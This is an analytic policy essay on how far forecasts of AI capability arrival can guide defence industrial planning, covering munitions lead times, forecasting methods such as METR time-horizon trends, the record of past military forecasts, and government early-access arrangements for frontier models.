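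Pruet and colleagues themselves raise the most serious doubt about the value of forecasts. They argue that the debate over when much more capable AI will appear has narrowed to two years versus ten, and that both are very short compared with the time security institutions take to change. On this view, a more accurate forecast would not change what governments should do now. One security expert they interviewed said that officials already had the information but suffered from a "visceral belief gap".

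This may well be right for treaties and military doctrine. For factories, the difference between two years and ten is decisive, because a plant that takes four years to build will be ready within ten years but not within two. The doubt about whether a warning will be believed is harder to answer. A warning helps only if someone with a budget accepts it and has a first step to fund, so the third premise depends on governments, which often fail to act.

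### Being late costs more than being early

The recent war with Iran illustrates the risks of running short of weapons. Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026) reports a CSIS estimate that the United States used about 38 per cent of its THAADs and about 65 per cent of its Patriot interceptors, leaving fewer than 1,000 Patriots. Cancian and Park expect Patriot, THAAD and Tomahawk stocks to take at least three years to recover. Until then, they see a "window of vulnerability" in the western Pacific. Japan may have to wait longer for 400 Tomahawks it has ordered, and Ukraine may have to wait longer for Patriots.

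The Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* estimates that the United States has less than 10 per cent of the interceptors it would need for a war with China. Heritage is a conservative think tank that campaigns for more missile defence, and any such estimate depends heavily on the assumed length and intensity of the war.

Late buying can also be expensive. CSIS found that the price of one version of the SM-3 interceptor rose from about $9 million in the 2021 budget to nearly $24 million for missiles bought with supplemental funds in 2024. CSIS considers this an extreme case and blames uncertain funding. Unexpected AI progress did not cause any of these shortages, so they are evidence about the effects of acting late in general.

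Doshi and colleagues argue that the risks of delay and defeat far outweigh those of waste and poor quality. They expect some investments to fail and want to limit the extra risk to particular weapons, a particular war and a fixed period. Their argument is about Taiwan, where they think the danger is highest in the next two years, and they judge the balance of risks rather than calculate it.

The Pentagon, however, has a long record of paying for technology before it works. GAO reports that the Army has tried three times in eight years to develop augmented-reality headgear for soldiers, and that the programme has produced thousands of units but no operational capability. GAO also found that, of 40 programmes that joined the Pentagon's fast acquisition route between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technology when they joined. The route is supposed to take no more than five years. The F-15EX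 fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full production within that time. Of the eight immature programmes still on the route, seven need further development before they can provide anything usable.

The case for the Pentagon buying early is strong for equipment and materials that are useful whenever AI arrives, and weak for specialised AI equipment whose technology is unfinished. A Patriot delivered two years before an AI-guided missile threat appears can still shoot down ordinary missiles. Headgear that does not work gives no protection and uses money that could have bought Patriots. False alarms also waste money, and people who compare a lost war with a wasted contract usually leave out how likely each is.

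### How much warning is enough

The first two premises can be combined in a subtraction:

*warning needed before demonstration = lead time − interval from demonstration to military need*

Suppose that building a plant and producing its first useful output takes 48 months, and that armed forces will need the output 18 months after someone first demonstrates the AI capability. To deliver on time, the planner must start 48 − 18 = 30 months before the demonstration. A planner who has no warning and starts on the day of the demonstration will deliver 30 months late.

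Both values are illustrative, although 48 months falls between the first and last deliveries of a JASSM order. The next table varies them. Its 12-month row would suit a simple drone, the 36-month row an interceptor, the 60-month row a slow chip plant, and the 132-month row an entirely new weapon.

| Lead time | Need after 6 months | Need after 18 months | Need after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | None | None |
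| 36 months | 30 | 18 | None |
| 48 months | 42 | 30 | 12 |
| 60 months | 54 | 42 | 24 |
| 132 months | 126 | 114 | 96 |

A one-month error in estimating either the project's length or the time until the need arises changes the warning required by one month. If a 48-month project takes 60 months, the planner needs 42 months of warning instead of 30. If the need also arises after 6 months instead of 18, the planner needs 54 months of warning.

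Planning on averages is risky for the same reason. If the 48-month lead time and 18-month interval are averages, and errors are equally likely in either direction, 30 months of warning will be too little about half the time. Suppose the lead time has a standard deviation of 12 months and the interval one of 9, and the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped. The difference then has a standard deviation of √(12² + 9²) = 15 months, and the planner needs about 43 months of warning to be ready in four cases out of five. Real schedules mostly run late, so even 43 months is probably too little.

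Planners can also use the formula to answer the argument that two years and ten are much the same. With the illustrative values, if the demonstration is two years away, forces will need the equipment in 42 months, and a planner who starts today will be six months late. If it is ten years away, the planner can wait seven and a half years before starting.

Sometimes the need comes before the demonstration. A spy can record encrypted messages today and keep them until a machine can read them, a practice that NIST calls "harvest now, decrypt later". If a secret has to last ten years, its owner needs the new encryption ten years before anyone can break the old kind. The interval from demonstration to need is then −120 months. If replacing the encryption takes 60 months, planners need 60 − (−120) = 180 months of warning, or fifteen years.

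Almost nobody receives warnings as long as those in the lower half of the table. The June executive order envisages 30 days of early access to new models, which would help with software patches and little else. At the other extreme, Danzig has said that 10 to 20 years pass between imagining how an army might use a tank and manufacturing it, according to Reed College's account of a lecture in which he questioned how well anyone can predict. An AI forecast that far ahead is unlikely to justify a particular tank, but it could be a reason to leave room in the design for new electronics.

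### Commercial firms may build the capacity anyway

The large cloud companies are on course to spend about $725 billion on new data centres and equipment in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says it will be a long time*. That is more than twenty times what the Pentagon wants for its own AI infrastructure. If private investors are already building faster than any defence plan would, a defence forecast of AI's arrival does not increase the supply of computing power.

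This is largely true of general-purpose computing, although the Pentagon still has to wait for it. TSMC's Arizona capacity has been sold out through 2027 since early 2025, and Wei has told shareholders that it will be a "very long time" before plants in the United States can fully meet American customers' needs. Quartz (2026) reports that slow permits and a shortage of skilled construction workers are holding back the company's $165 billion programme in Arizona, so money alone evidently does not remove the lead time.

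For computing that already exists, the relevant lead time is how long a government needs to take it over. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring this as "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a policy decision to use computing for a national purpose and the capacity coming online. If the Pentagon could redirect suitable data centres within a few months, perhaps by using the priority powers in the Defense Production Act, it would need much less warning than if it had to build them. Nobody appears to have published a figure for this latency, and a public exercise to find one would be cheap compared with a data centre.

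Commercial demand does much less to expand production of weapons than of processors, because no cloud company needs rocket motors, missile seekers or military explosives. Doshi and colleagues want the government to pay directly for these production lines where firms have no financial reason to expand them. One example is CL-20, a powerful explosive that has no large-scale production line. A forecast is more useful for these items than for processors, because only a defence buyer is likely to act on it.

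### A faster industrial base might not need forecasts

The other option is to shorten the lead time until planners need no warning. In the table, planners with a 12-month lead time need no warning if the military need follows the demonstration by 18 months. A government might then do better to spend on factories that can switch products quickly than on experts who estimate dates.

*Out of Ammo* makes the best case for this approach, although it is about Taiwan, not AI forecasting. Doshi and colleagues recommend "precise mass": cheap, expendable drones, sensors and missiles that factories can make in large numbers. They believe the United States could expand production of these weapons and sensors within two years, and cite the war in Ukraine as evidence that this pace is possible. The LUCAS attack drone costs $35,000, and several manufacturers could build the same proven design at once. The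 Pentagon's Gauntlets programme aims to buy 300,000 short-range drones in short production runs and bring the price down to $2,300 each.

The objection is mostly right for equipment like this. A planner who can get drones within a year of ordering them has little use for a forecast that puts their arrival in 2029 rather than 2030.

The United States has not yet achieved this speed, however. In 2025 Congress provided at least $7.7 billion to expand precise mass, and more than 90 per cent of it was still unspent when Doshi and colleagues wrote in August 2026. They blame a government shutdown and disputes within the executive branch, among other causes. A factory that can fill an order in six months is of little help if the order takes a year to arrive. Cheap weapons also do not remove the need for expensive ones, because many low-cost munitions have to be carried close to their targets by ships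 or aircraft that can survive there, and those take years to build.

The fast factories also depend on slower ones further up the supply chain. Doshi and colleagues list carbon fibre, microelectronics and the ingredients of explosives among the items that slow production. They doubt that existing investments in critical materials will yield enough for a war in 2027 or 2028, and they recommend stockpiling such items in advance, so someone must decide early what to store and how much.

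AI may shorten both the lead time and the interval between a demonstration and the military need. If reforms cut the lead time from 48 months to 24, but the need comes 3 months after a demonstration instead of 18, the planner still needs 21 months of warning, only nine fewer than before. A faster industrial base is still worth having, because it helps in wars unrelated to AI and when forecasts are wrong. Planners would then need forecasts for the chips, explosives and machine tools that a fast factory must already have when the order comes, rather than for the finished drone.

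## How accurately arrival dates can be forecast

A planner who needs 30 months' warning of a laboratory demonstration can work with a forecast that is off by six months. An error of five years would make the forecast useless for ordering a factory, though it may still help with slower decisions, such as which research to fund. AI forecasters rely mainly on expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. Most of their dates are for when a capability first exists, so a planner who wants fielded equipment has to add time for testing and adoption.

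### Asking experts and markets

The simplest way to forecast arrival dates is to ask the people who build AI. In their April 2026 RAND review, Sarma and colleagues rely on a 2023 survey of AI researchers as the latest large one. The median respondent saw an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and an even chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116.

Some of the 69-year gap is reasonable, because full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. But the respondents probably did not expect adoption to take seven decades, and the review attributes part of the gap to wording. The dates are also unstable. Similar surveys a year earlier gave 2060 and 2164, and the smaller of the two shifts, 13 years, is longer than a major American weapon programme usually takes to enter service.

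Researchers know the technology but have no record of correctly predicting when it will arrive. One analysis of 95 old predictions found that experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those in predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were asked, although this evidence comes from a small set of predictions.

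Prediction markets and forecasting platforms combine many people's estimates and reward those who are right. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, one of the largest platforms, was that human-level AI would arrive in about 2070. By early 2026, the median had moved to about 2033. That is 14 years earlier than the survey's 2047, but Metaculus uses a definition that is easier to meet. Platforms need questions that can eventually be settled, and these are usually narrower than what researchers mean by human-level AI.

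These platforms are well calibrated on short-term questions, meaning events they rate at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. Distant questions are harder for them. On platforms where traders stake money, a bet on 2046 ties that money up for twenty years. At 4 per cent interest, a guaranteed dollar in twenty years is worth about 46 cents today, so even a trader who knew the answer would have little reason to correct a wrong price. Few people trade such questions, and a wealthy participant with an interest in the answer can move the price.

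### Models based on computing power

The best-known model of this kind is Biological Anchors, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. It estimates how much computing a machine would need to match the human brain, then projects when a developer could afford that much. Stripped of detail, the calculation is

years to arrival = log(computing needed ÷ computing used today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

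The computing used to train frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a modeller who underestimates the computing required by a factor of 1,000 gets a date about four years too early. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the same mistake would make the date 17 years too early. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several factors of ten, and nobody has shown that matching that power would be enough.

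Cotra's 2020 median arrival date was around 2050. Analysts who have since put newer data on computing and software efficiency into models of this type get dates around 2030. The models' assumptions are explicit, so a reader can see which one is responsible if a forecast is wrong. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and its results depend mostly on how much of that research AI can take over. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically replicated either model.

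### Extrapolating a trend

The most popular trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. METR runs a model on more than a hundred tasks, fits a curve that relates success to task length, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

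METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that this horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. According to the personal blog *AGI Progress Journal*, in February 2026 METR shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 123, with an uncertainty interval of 100 to 149 days.

Suppose a planner wants to know when AI will have even odds of completing a software project that takes an expert a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is a convenient starting point, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Getting from 12 to 2,000 takes log₂(2,000 ÷ 12) = 7.4 doublings, so

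arrival = February 2026 + 7.4 × doubling time.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | Low end of METR's interval | February 2028 |
| 123 days | METR's estimate since 2023 | July 2028 |
| 149 days | High end of METR's interval | February 2029 |
| 165 days | METR's earlier estimate | June 2029 |
| 7 months | The trend since 2019 | May 2030 |

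Every day added to the doubling time delays arrival by more than a week. METR's revision shortened the doubling time by 42 days, which brought the arrival date forward by ten months. Using the longer trend instead of the recent one delays it by 22 months. If this capability required the 48-month plant from the earlier example, and armed forces needed the plant's output 18 months after the demonstration, work should have started in January 2026 on the recent trend, so a planner in December 2026 would be eleven months late. On the longer trend, work should start in November 2027, and the same planner would still have eleven months before it had to begin.

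Errors in the measurements matter less than this choice. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would shift the arrival date forecast here by at most three months. A systematic error in the estimates of human task times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months.

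The distance of the extrapolation is a more serious problem. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and 2,000 hours is 125 times that. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some work but were weaker on work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in code and mathematics but hard in tasks such as choosing a research direction.

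Most military uses are also very different from METR's software tasks. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If AI's horizon in some military task were a hundredth of its horizon in software, and doubled just as fast, it would reach any given length 6.6 doublings after the software horizon did, a delay of 27 months at 123 days per doubling.

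Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap within software research. At 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If constant, this gap would mean a delay of 20 to 22 months. But Naam finds that it grew between June and October 2026, so horizons in real work may be doubling more slowly than METR's. The ratios are rough because the companies' figures and METR's describe different kinds of work, but they are a good reason not to treat a test result as a date for useful automation.

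A deeper objection to any such curve is Lewis's (2026) argument in *General capability* that AI capability has no true unit of measurement comparable to degrees for temperature. The hours a task takes a human are a convenient substitute, but going from one hour to two may be a very different improvement from going from 1,000 to 2,000. The curve can still predict the next reading, but it is much less informative about what a model with a 2,000-hour horizon could do for a navy.

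### How military forecasts from the 1990s turned out

Older forecasts of military technology can now be checked against what happened, which is not yet possible for forecasts of human-level AI. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected predictions for 2020 from five works of the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on future warfare, an Army study, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They drew 81 statements about ground warfare from these works, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided", and left out any too vague to judge.

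Ten senior Army scientists each graded statements in their own fields, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". Each statement had at least four assessors, for a total of 637 assessments. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. Where assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave more weight to those who knew the field best.

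The mean accuracy was 0.76. The 38 statements about information technologies, which covered sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical technologies, such as vehicles, weapons and protection, averaged 0.65. The worst category, weapons fired at visible targets, scored 0.50. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.0044). An older study by Albright found the same pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. Albright attributes this to computers already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

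These results seem encouraging for AI, which is an information technology. Three of the five sources even foresaw swarms of armed drones. But Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14 per cent of those further out. The long-range forecasts they assessed mostly looked less far ahead than those from the 1990s, because they excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers.

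Much of the disagreement comes from how forecasts are scored. Fye and colleagues judged forecasts that named a year, and counted one as correct if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast interval on either side of that year. For a forecast made in 1996 for 2020, the interval is 24 years and 30 per cent of it is about seven, so the event has to happen between 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti require only that it happen by 2020. If the technology arrived in 2005, they would give the forecast the full score of 1, while Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong. A planner who had relied on the forecast and timed a factory for 2020 would be 15 years late.

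Other features of the 1990s exercise also raise the score. Kott and Perconti awarded partial credit, although they also made the forecasts stricter by removing caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". Some forecasts were easy, such as the one that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield. Others contradict each other, such as the forecasts that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. Such a pair will usually produce one success whatever happens. No comparison shows how an uninformed guesser would have scored.

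The score also leaves out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti did not count these misses, and they acknowledge that this is probably the most profound limitation of their study. They add that studies of technology forecasting generally share it. An accuracy of 0.76 on 81 statements is equivalent to about 62 successes. If, hypothetically, 40 other important technologies appeared without a forecast, forecasters would have anticipated 62 of 102, or 61 per cent. If 120 did, they would have anticipated only 34 per cent. For a defence planner, failing to foresee an enemy capability is likely to be the most damaging kind of error.

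Long-range forecasts therefore seem to predict what will become feasible well, but not when. Some of the evidence on dates is slightly more encouraging. TechCast, a long-running project that asks experts when technologies will reach 30 per cent adoption in industrialised countries, reports that its ten-year forecasts have an average error of between three years in one direction and one in the other. Even a three-year error would use up all the warning a planner has for a 48-month plant.

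### Forecasts against outcomes in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow for tasks where a computer can check the answer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra's median forecast for the longest measured time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. The record at the time of the forecast was about five hours, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. At METR's recent doubling time, the record would have passed 24 hours in June and 40 in September. The forecast was too low even though Cotra had allowed for some acceleration. It is difficult to score exactly because by May the leading models had become too capable for the tasks used to measure them.

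Progress in mathematics departed further from its trend. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems mathematicians and AI had resolved. They had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a full year was four, so a forecast based on that pace would have been two in six months, too low by a factor of 16.

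Experts who thought about AI specifically did not agree either. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30 per cent. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Under a common scoring rule, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, the confident group gets a penalty of 0.04 and the doubtful group 0.49. One event cannot show who forecasts better in general, but the experts disagreed this widely about something only a year away.

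Assessments of what AI can do now go out of date almost as quickly. The RAND review's table of AI's status as of February 2026 describes models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in areas such as cybersecurity. In the same month, Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the model that found and exploited flaws without human help. The table also places models well below experts on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical problems, but the Riemann hypothesis was proved nine months later.

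The biggest recent revision concerns AI's contribution to its own development. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, its authors' forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had published results from its own model. Even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

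The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher", defined as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, has changed his date especially often. It was about 2027 in early 2025, about 2030 by the end of that year, before 2029 in August 2026, and 2027 again in November, although the milestone was not exactly the same each time. These revisions may all have been sensible responses to new evidence, but a factory manager who followed them would have stopped and restarted the project within two years.

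Two other modellers reacted similarly to METR's estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI will automate AI research sooner than Davidson had thought. Davidson is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing for experiments could still hold it back.

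These revisions should not count as three independent confirmations, because they all respond to the same report and Cotra works at METR, though not on that project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Researchers at METR and Anthropic are also uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

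Forecasts about messy work have overestimated the pace of progress more often than they have underestimated it. Naam's comparison is one example, and at 80 per cent reliability the original *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 implied horizons more than 100 times as long as OpenAI's and Google's internal figures. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the result is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that rely on developers' own reports of their productivity, as one of the AI Futures Project's methods does.

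AI has become good at forecasting. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points. The questions came from May to August 2026, so the result applies to events a few months away and doesn't show that either bots or professionals can forecast whether a capability will arrive in 2032. Planners can, however, now get reasonable short-range forecasts cheaply and update them as often as they like.

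### Which signals are reliable

Sarma and colleagues rate the evidence behind AI timelines by how consistent and independent it is. They do not rate it by how well it has predicted dates, because there are too few outcomes to compare:

- *High:* growth in computing, capital investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates.
- *Medium:* the continuation of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing and data used to train it.
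- *Low:* specific arrival dates and forecasts of economic impact.

The low rating for specific dates is easy to accept after 2026, but the high rating for the movement of forecasts is more doubtful. Surveys, markets and models have moved in the same direction, but the people behind them read the same charts and often know one another. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly share METR's chart, and that the AI Futures Project called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. A flaw in that chart could shift the forecasts from several supposedly separate methods at once.

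Capital investment is also hard to interpret as evidence about arrival dates. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres evidently take fast progress seriously, but they may be spending mainly because they fear falling behind a rival. They are also often the ones that publish the earliest dates. Investment is much better evidence of how much computing capacity will exist in two years than of what AI will be able to do with that capacity.

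Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's Law began as an observation about how many components fitted on a chip. Chipmakers then built their industry roadmap around it, and companies expected to lose business if they fell behind. Gordon Moore called such a prediction more or less self-fulfilling. Forecasting an early date for powerful AI can likewise help bring it about sooner by drawing money and staff into the field, while forecasting a late one can make investors and governments complacent.

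Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Lifland and colleagues follow their 2027 date with a call to pause frontier development or slow it substantially. If governments agreed, superhuman AI researchers would probably arrive later, and the forecast would look wrong because people had believed it. The date therefore depends on their assumption that there will be no deliberate slowdown. Defence forecasts have the same problem, since a rival may speed up its own programme after reading that the United States expects a capability by 2029. A date is easier to use, and to score later, if forecasters list the policies and spending they assumed.

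### What planners can usefully ask, and how far ahead

Forecasts are most dependable when they look no more than about a year ahead and a test can settle the question. A good question for a forecasting platform or a panel of bots is whether a released model will be able to find a given class of software flaw by next summer. An answer months ahead can help a planner who is hiring people to install patches or ordering drones that take a year to arrive, but it cannot help with planning a new plant.

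Forecasts made one to three years ahead can give planners a range of dates for software capabilities that a computer can check. In the worked example, METR's statistical interval alone runs from February 2028 to February 2029, and the older trend extends it to May 2030. A range this wide can justify starting the preparations that take longest, such as securing a site or an explosive ingredient, but not setting a factory's opening date. Judging by 2026, planners should also expect some capabilities to arrive earlier than forecast.

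Computing capacity is easier to forecast over the same period, because chip plants and data centres take years to build and outsiders can watch the construction. A planner can make a fair estimate of how many advanced chips American plants will produce in 2028 from the plants that already exist or have broken ground, though permits and labour shortages can delay the unfinished ones.

Arrival dates are harder to forecast for physical systems that contain AI than for the software itself. A forecast that a drone will navigate without GPS in a demonstration by 2028 may be fairly safe. When the drone will qualify for use under enemy jamming also depends on test ranges, budgets and what the enemy does next, and the 1990s record suggests less confidence about the hardware. It makes sense to ask for separate dates for demonstration, qualification and fielding, with the widest range for fielding.

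Forecasts more than ten years ahead are useful for judging whether a technology will be feasible at all. Forecasters in the 1990s did this well, particularly for sensors and networks. Such a judgement is enough to choose research programmes, or to justify leaving spare power and space for computers in a ship that will serve until the 2080s. Forecasting the year of arrival is pointless if only one long-range date in seven falls within even a generous window.

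No method gives planners a usable date for human-level AI in general, for a discovery with no earlier trend, or for a capability that a rival is hiding. Forecasters can still estimate a probability for each, and a 10 per cent chance within three years may be enough to justify a cheap precaution. They can also say what evidence would change their forecasts, such as a longer time horizon on messy work or independent confirmation of METR's estimate for Anthropic.

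## Who can tell the government in advance

Outside forecasters work from public evidence and usually cannot see unreleased models or a rival's laboratories. AI developers, government testers, intelligence agencies and national laboratories can each see some of what forecasters miss. But they mostly know about systems that already exist, so they can usually warn the government only after the laboratory demonstration. A planner whose factory takes four years to build may have to start well before then.

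### What each source can see

Nobody appears to keep a public record of how much notice each source has given, so the periods in this table are rough judgements.

| Source | What it sees | Likely notice | Reasons to withhold or exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Unreleased models, and their own plans for training and data centres | Weeks or months before release; perhaps a year or two for plans | Withhold to protect trade secrets and avoid restrictions; exaggerate to attract investors and customers |
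| Government testers | Models that developers agree to share | About a month before outside partners get access | Withhold to protect classified methods |
| Intelligence agencies | Rivals' purchases, construction, staff and communications | Years for a shipyard, possibly none for an algorithm | Withhold to protect sources; exaggerate because missing a threat looks worse than a false alarm |
| National laboratories | Weapons science and their own experiments | Years for a broad class of threat, but rarely a date | Withhold classified results; exaggerate to win funding |
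| Outside forecasters | Public tests, spending and research | Years, with wide ranges | Little to withhold; exaggerate to gain attention or support a policy |

Developers are usually the first to know what a model can do. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Developers also know how much computing capacity they have ordered for the next two years and what they intend to train with it. That information would be more useful to an industrial planner than early notice of a finished model.

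AI developers have reasons to advertise their progress and reasons to keep quiet about it. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic promotes its commercial promise and warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Warnings from staff can also fail to get outside the company. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised unheeded concerns about model cybersecurity months before a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the breach.

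Government testers depend on what developers show them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have volunteered theirs since 2024, and other leading developers followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was still urging Meta to join its voluntary review in late June 2026. An official who relied on the review would have had no early notice of Meta's models.

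National laboratories can tell the government which kinds of threat are becoming plausible. Generous and colleagues, writing from one of these laboratories, argue that it is often easier to warn about a class of threats than to work out how to create such a threat. Predicting dates is much harder. For example, researchers using older methods found about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year. At that rate, an analyst in 2015 would have expected it to take 160 years to find nearly 400,000 more, but AI identified that many within a decade. Generous and colleagues also report that the defence establishment lacks the computing and the flexible purchasing rules to use the most powerful models for many of its most important needs. Commercial customers may therefore discover what a new model can do before weapons scientists do.

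Apart from developers' own plans, only outside forecasts regularly come before the demonstration. They are the least certain kind of notice in the table, but the only kind that leaves enough time to build a new plant.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Mythos Preview showed how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. It gave the NSA and several other agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

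The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help the government choose those partners.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes it as the 30 days before publication, but under the order's wording the government could have more than 30 days before publication if the partners test the model for some weeks first. It could also have less, because "up to 30 days" allows a developer to offer only a week.

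An earlier draft proposed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before the planned signing because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. His adviser David Sacks called the change to 30 days a "game changer", since developers could now take part without delaying their releases. The LessWrong commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* also describes the change as probably good, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

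Developers cannot refuse the label, even if they decline to share a model. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained in an X post quoted by Breaking Defense that the NSA decides by a benchmark companies can neither see nor contest. If a developer refuses early access, though, the NSA may be able to test the model only after its release, too late for the result to give advance notice.

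For industrial planning, a bigger limitation is that the classified test measures only cyber capabilities. A high score doesn't show when AI will pilot a drone through jamming or help a rival find submarines. The order also protects developers' secrets with nondisclosure rules and names no role for the Pentagon's acquisition chief, so the official who would order more missiles may never see the results. A supplier can't show its bank a classified score to get a loan.

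Outsiders cannot check how the framework deals with these problems. The administration finished it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News), or by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner's list of unknowns includes which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to allies such as Britain, which tests frontier models itself.

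### How the government has used early access

In the best-documented cases, the government used what it knew about new models to restrict access to them. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

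The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often criticises Trump, calls this a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI complied but did not want such government access to become the long-term default, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk-analysis firm RANE. RANE warns that the restrictions could slow American developers and help their Chinese competitors.

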